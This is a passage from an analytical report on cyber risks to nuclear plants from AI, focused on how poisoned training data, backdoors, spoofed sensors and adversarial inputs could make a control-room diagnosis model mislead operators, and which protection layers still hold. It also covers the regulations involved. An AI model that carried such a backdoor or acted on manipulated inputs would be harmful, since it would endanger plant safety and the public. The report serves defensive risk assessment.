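The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July, is the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks to the country. Its entry on civil nuclear power combines physical and cyber attacks, which the 2025 edition treated separately. *UK's nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats* (Pashby, 2026) reports that the entry warns that AI can automate cyber attacks and reduce the skill they require.

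The register's scenario is milder than that warning may suggest. It describes a plant whose normal operation is disrupted while investigators confirm that the systems important to safety and security still work. EDF, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, pointed out to Pashby that this is not a safety accident. The UK government's *Cyber attack*, an entry in an earlier edition, described a scenario in which an attack could require a controlled shutdown as a precaution, with a temporary loss of supply to the grid.

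In both scenarios, much of the harm comes from no longer knowing which systems to trust. Spirito and Lamb expected a similar outcome from their poisoned forecaster. An attacker could therefore do real harm just by making operators doubt their readings, without hiding an accident. Neither scenario includes a model that gives the control room a wrong diagnosis.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a broader warning in its annual review on 3 November 2026, saying it was highly likely that criminals will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028 (Milmo, 2026, *AI-powered malware ‘highly likely’ to be used to hack UK infrastructure*). The forecast covers sectors from energy to food and health, so it could come true without an attack on a nuclear plant. Ransomware usually makes files unusable until the victim pays, which for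 a diagnosis system would be more like the outage at Davis-Besse than like false data injection.

The review's comments on governments are more relevant to spoofing, which requires patience and knowledge of the plant. It names China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure and says it is highly likely that China intends to do so (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). It also discusses a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid, which Britain and the EU blamed on Russia's security service. The attack could have cut power to 500,000 people if it had worked.

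In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient and to let them work on a larger scale, but not to change what they want. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said the danger was growing because attackers can now find old weaknesses much more quickly, not because AI has "invented new ways to attack us". Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that officials had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the rise in newly discovered flaws.

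AI that finds flaws in old software could affect nuclear plants mainly by making it easier for attackers to reach plant data. Researchers assume this access in most attack experiments. In a forecast on the website of Britain's nuclear regulator, the industrial security company Dragos expects plants to find it harder to rely on isolation from outside networks as they replace old equipment. AI can help defenders find and fix the same flaws, but a plant may need longer than an office to test and install each repair.

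### Attacks on diagnosis models

None of the incidents above was an attack on a learned diagnosis model. That is weak evidence of safety, because there have been few such models to attack. A simple calculation shows how weak. Suppose attacks happen independently at an average rate of λ per plant per year, N is the number of plant-years in which such models have been in use, and a share d of attacks becomes public. The chance of no public report is then

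P(no report) = exp(−λNd)

Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the silence leaves reasonably plausible:

λ = 3 / (Nd)

If ten plants had used such models for one year and every attack became public, the absence of reports would still be compatible with up to 0.3 attacks per plant per year, or three attacks across the ten plants. If only one attack in five became public, the limit would rise to 15 attacks across the ten plants. With no plants using the models, N is zero and the absence of reports sets no limit. After 1,000 plant-years with full disclosure and no reported attacks, the limit would be 0.003 attacks per plant per year.

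Nobody outside the industry knows the value of d, but it is probably well below one. Nuclear Engineering International's *Playing catch-up on cyber safety* quotes a report by the think tank Chatham House, which says that regulators tend to discuss security gaps only with the affected operator and that concern about public perception hinders openness. The Stack's *Nuclear sector lacks understanding of cybersecurity threat landscape, thinktank warns* also notes that little information about incidents is public. At Kudankulam, for example, the company confirmed the infection only after rumours of it had spread.

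Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed account of a weakness could help attackers. Regulators could still publish how many plants use diagnosis models and how many attacks have been confirmed, without naming the plants or describing the weaknesses.

Even full disclosure would cover only attacks that someone recognised. Staff who found a wrong reading might recalibrate the sensor and record a fault. At Natanz, the operators could investigate broken centrifuges, but an attack that caused one wrong diagnosis might leave no evidence as obvious if the crew soon corrected it. To investigate such an attack later, a plant would need to have kept the model's input data, the version of the model in use, and an independent record from the sensors.

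## What limits the harm from a wrong diagnosis

A wrong diagnosis on a control-room screen does not move a valve or a control rod. For an operator support system to endanger a plant, the model has to name the wrong fault, the operators have to act on that answer (or hold back because of it), and the automatic protection system has to fail to stop the result. The chance of harm in any one event is then

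P(harm) = P(wrong diagnosis) × P(operators follow it | wrong diagnosis) × P(protection fails | both)

where the vertical bar means "given". With invented values of 10%, 20% and 0.1%, harm would follow in 2 of every 100,000 events. The last value is the easiest to get wrong, because the protection system may be less reliable in exactly the events that mislead the model. If one wrong diagnosis in a hundred came from false readings that also blinded the protection system, the result would rise elevenfold, to 22 in 100,000.

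### Protection that ignores the model

A reactor's protection system follows fixed rules. When a measured quantity such as pressure crosses its limit, the system scrams the reactor or starts emergency cooling, regardless of which fault a model or an operator has diagnosed. A small shift in a reading, such as a quarter of a standard deviation, can change a classifier's answer, but it affects a limit check only if the reading is already very close to the limit.

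Protection systems also measure each important quantity several times. In a common design, four channels, each with its own sensor, power supply and electronics, vote on whether to act, and two votes are enough. One false reading can then neither block a scram nor cause one. Blocking it takes three. If each channel has a 1% chance of failing when needed, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least three fail is

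4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

or 4 in a million. Independence is a strong assumption, though. If one failure in twenty had a cause common to all four channels, such as the same calibration mistake, the chance of a blocked scram would be about 500 in a million. Radio interference can be a common cause too, since it shifted two separate thermocouples in much the same way in Tu and colleagues' test chamber.

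Designers usually guard against common-cause failures through diversity. They set shutdown limits on different quantities, such as pressure and neutron count, or build a backup from different equipment, so that one mistake is unlikely to affect both. But a backup may still share sensors with the system it backs up. US regulations (10 CFR 50.62) require pressurised water reactors to have equipment that starts the auxiliary feedwater and stops the turbine if a scram fails. Everything after the sensor output must be different from the scram system, but the equipment can use the same sensors, so false readings could cause both systems to respond wrongly.

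A one-way link, such as the data diode at Purdue's reactor, prevents an intruder who takes over the diagnosis server from using the link to reach the protection system. It does not stop false readings or a backdoor, and a wrong diagnosis can still affect the plant through the operators, who read it and work the controls.

| Cause of the wrong diagnosis | What still protects the plant | How that protection could fail too |
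|---|---|---|
| One degraded or spoofed sensor | Voting among channels | Too few of the other channels are working |
| Several similar sensors wrong together | Shutdown limits on other quantities | The backup relies on the same sensors |
| False data injected on the model's side of the one-way link | The whole protection system, which still has the true readings | Operators believe the false picture and override it |
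| False data injected before the protection system and the model receive it | Separately wired sensors and local gauges | Every safeguard takes its data from the shared path |
| Poisoned training data or a backdoor | The whole protection system | Operators follow the wrong advice after the scram |

Diagnosis still matters after a scram. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at roughly 1.5% of full power an hour after shutdown, which is 45 megawatts for a reactor that was producing 3,000 megawatts of heat. The core at Three Mile Island melted after a successful scram because the operators had cut back the cooling. A scram also doesn't close a ruptured steam generator tube, which the crew has to identify and isolate. Automatic protection therefore protects the plant better in the first minutes of an accident than in the following hours, when more depends on what the operators believe.

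### How operators respond to false information

KAERI's concern that a confident but wrong diagnosis could lead operators into errors is still a hypothesis. Chae and colleagues did not test it on operators, and nobody appears to have published a test of how licensed reactor crews respond to wrong AI diagnoses.

The closest nuclear experiment gave operators false instrument readings but no AI advice. In *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019) put two licensed operators in a full-scale simulator at Idaho National Laboratory. The crew faced two kinds of loss-of-coolant accident, one through a relief valve that stuck open and one through valves that let high-pressure water into a low-pressure system. They faced each accident once with true readings and twice with some instruments falsely showing normal conditions.

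The core had enough cooling in all six runs. The operators noticed that some readings did not fit their control actions, and joked that one run could have been a cyber attack. They told the researchers that their job was to follow the written procedures and that diagnosis normally comes after the plant is stable.

This is encouraging but very thin evidence. Even if a crew failed 53% of the time, it would still get through four falsified runs without a failure about once in twenty attempts:

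(1 − 0.53)⁴ ≈ 0.05

That calculation also treats the four runs as independent, although the same two people did all of them. Automatic safety systems acted during the runs, so the result does not show how the crew would have managed alone. Adams and colleagues found no significant difference in workload or self-rated performance between true and false readings. But the runs with true readings came first, when the operators were still having trouble finding the right panels, which probably made those runs feel harder than they were.

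*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* describes an experiment outside the nuclear field in which participants ran a simulated environmental control process with the help of an automated aid. The aid gave perfect advice for several trials, then either disappeared or gave wrong advice without warning. Wrong advice harmed the accuracy of participants' fault diagnosis much more than missing advice did. This supports KAERI's hypothesis, because operators would come to trust a diagnosis model in the same way if it had been right for years. However, a reactor crew can check the advice against procedures, colleagues and separate instruments.

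Relying on procedures could limit the harm, because a crew following a symptom-based procedure may never need the model's diagnosis. But the last module of KAERI's system recommends which procedure to use, so an error could affect the step the Idaho crew relied on most. The harm also depends on where the data went wrong, because the panel readings will conflict with a wrong diagnosis only if they are still accurate.

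The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators say in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that operators may second-guess an opaque system even when it is right, or trust it so completely that they stop checking. Operators learn to trust their panels because the instruments are predictable and easy to compare with one another, and most neural networks are neither. The regulators suggest displaying uncertainty, adding alarms for doubtful performance and training operators to recognise AI failures. Displaying uncertainty may be the least useful of these against an attacker, because a model given manipulated inputs can give wrong answers with high confidence, as Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier did.

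To test KAERI's hypothesis, researchers would give different crews the same simulated accident with correct advice, confident wrong advice, hesitant wrong advice or no advice. They would count wrong actions and measure how long each crew took to correct them. If confident wrong advice raised the share of crews taking a wrong action from 10% to 40%, the researchers would need about 30 crews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a difference that large. Few organisations could borrow that many licensed crews, which may be why the Idaho pilot had only one crew.

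### What regulators require and recommend

The main US rule on computer security at reactors, eCFR's *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, is older than most of the models it might now have to cover. Owners of operating plants had until November 2009 to submit a cyber security plan for the NRC's approval. The rule requires them to protect the integrity of data and software in digital systems that serve safety, security or emergency response, but it has no separate requirements for trained models.

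It is unclear whether this rule covers an advisory diagnosis tool. In 2014, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked the NRC to narrow the rule's scope, largely to equipment that could directly cause core damage or the sabotage of spent fuel. The agency refused in *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks* (2021). The narrower version would probably have excluded an advisory tool. Under the existing rule, an owner would find it harder to exclude the tool just because it controls nothing.

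The NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71 explains how to comply with the rule and recommends several layers of defence. The current version dates from 2023, and the NRC released a draft revision on 23 June among its *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026). The draft accompanies a proposed rule, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), that would shift security regulation, including cyber security, from detailed prescriptions towards performance targets. Such targets could suit AI well because a plant could be required to show that its model withstands a stated class of attack, though someone would first have to define the test.

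On AI itself, the agency's position is that existing rules mostly suffice. It commissioned a review of its regulations and more than 500 guides, published in October 2024, and an NRC page updated on 5 November 2026 still describes the framework as "generally sufficient". (The page calls the technology "super intelligence", a term that the agency is adopting under a September executive order, according to the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* page.)

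The details are less settled. Dennis's *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (2025) reports that the review found possible gaps in 71 guides. An NRC working group preferred to fill them with new guidance and ranked new rules among the less desirable options. It also observed that, without guidance, applicants and reviewers struggle to judge whether an application is complete. In May 2026, the agency began looking for a contractor to list the uses of AI at reactors and compare their cyber risks with Regulatory Guide 5.71. In its request, the agency acknowledged that AI could require new cyber security guidance (Washington Technology, *NRC seeks research foundation for AI regulation in nuclear plants*, 2026).

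The joint principles come closest to addressing corrupted data. ONR's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024) presents them as the first collaboration of its kind between international regulators. The principles have no legal force, and the three agencies state that their joint paper is neither a requirement nor guidance.

| Document | Status in 2026 | Data integrity | Origin of training data | Adversarial testing |
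|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber security rule | Binding | Mandatory for covered systems | No specific requirement | No specific requirement |
| Joint principles | Voluntary | Careful checks throughout the system's life | Caution about data and software from outside sources | Monitoring for attacks, but no set test |
| NRC's 2024 review | Recommendations to the agency | New guidance on data quality | Not among its six recommendations | New guidance on tests for rare events, not attacks |

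In Britain, an owner has to show the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) that it has adequately controlled the risks of whatever it installs. The joint paper works through the example of an AI system that helps reactor operators make decisions. No standard exists for such a system, so the owner would identify the existing standards that apply, look for gaps and add safeguards to cover them. ONR's general *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014) is one of the starting points. The three regulators do not expect agreed standards for nuclear AI soon.

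The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises governments and cannot impose security rules on a plant. It published guides on computer security in 2018 and 2021, and a 2022 publication covers cyber risks in the supply chain, including risks relevant to the sources of training data and software. These publications cover computer systems in general. According to slides on the NRC website, an IAEA group was drafting a document in 2023 on AI in the nuclear power industry that would consider how autonomous each system is and how much its failure matters.

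Even if the rules required adversarial testing, it would not be enough to prove a model safe. The joint paper states that no method yet exists for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail, and that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance. Nobody can therefore defensibly estimate the chance of a wrong diagnosis in the formula above. To show that a plant is safe, its owner must assume that the model will sometimes be wrong and rely on the operators and the protection system.

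### Advice or control

The argument that today's risk is small depends on how plants use AI. An Oak Ridge National Laboratory report, *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria*, states that nuclear plants use AI mainly for applications that are not safety-related. KAERI's prototype only gives advice, which operators can compare with their instruments. Spirito and Lamb expected the safety systems to contain the damage even if a poisoned model controlled the plant. A misled advisory model is therefore unlikely to cause a core accident by itself.

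The case is weaker for less direct harm. The joint paper gives the example of an AI tool that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip can lead to a scram. If the protection system is needed f times a year and fails with probability p each time, it fails about

f × p

times a year. Doubling the number of scrams doubles the expected failures, even though nobody has touched the protection system. A diagnosis model that reports faults that do not exist could have the same effect if operators respond by shutting the reactor down.

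An advisory tool can affect safety even when people have plenty of time to check its answers. The three regulators sort AI systems by how autonomous they are and how much harm a failure could do. In their scheme, a tool that helps engineers design or maintain safety equipment has little autonomy but a high potential for harm, because an unnoticed error stays in the equipment.

Newer reactors may rely less on people. The NRC's Part 53 rules for advanced reactors, published on 30 March 2026, allow smaller crews and remote operation, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*. In May, the agency proposed more rules, Part 57, in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). According to an NRC summary, applicants could include features for off-site or autonomous operation, and Power Magazine reports that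 one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet.

An executive order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final version of Part 57. It was still a proposal in late October, when the NRC finalised a different rule, its first major change to reactor regulations under the order, as gHale reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026). A similar plan by the Chinese Academy of Sciences would use AI throughout a reactor's life, including to control its physical systems, according to Zaremba's *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (2026).

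If a controller acts on a model's diagnosis automatically, the second factor in the formula becomes one, because no operator can question the diagnosis first. Remote operation also weakens the one-way link. Readings can leave a plant through a data diode, but an operator in another city needs a path for sending commands back. If a fleet runs the same model, one backdoor or false pattern could work at every site. The joint paper identifies this risk of common failure for AI systems installed across several reactors.

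Small reactors reduce part of this risk because they produce less heat after shutdown. An hour after shutdown, a reactor that had been producing 10 megawatts of heat would still produce about 150 kilowatts, compared with 45 megawatts for the large reactor above. Many microreactor designs are meant to shed that heat without pumps or operators. Part 57 would cover only reactors with a comparably low risk, and their owners would match cyber protection to the possible consequences of an attack. Wrong actions could then be more likely but far less harmful. This argument depends on the reactor's physical design, so it does not justify running a large existing plant with a smaller crew and a more autonomous model.

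For AI that does control equipment, the three regulators suggest conventional limits on its outputs. For example, a simple device could block any command to withdraw the control rods faster than a fixed speed. The limit would hold whether the bad command came from a worn sensor, an attack or poisoned training data, because the device checks only the command. A limit that depended on a measured temperature or water level would be less secure, because the same false reading could affect both the model and the device.
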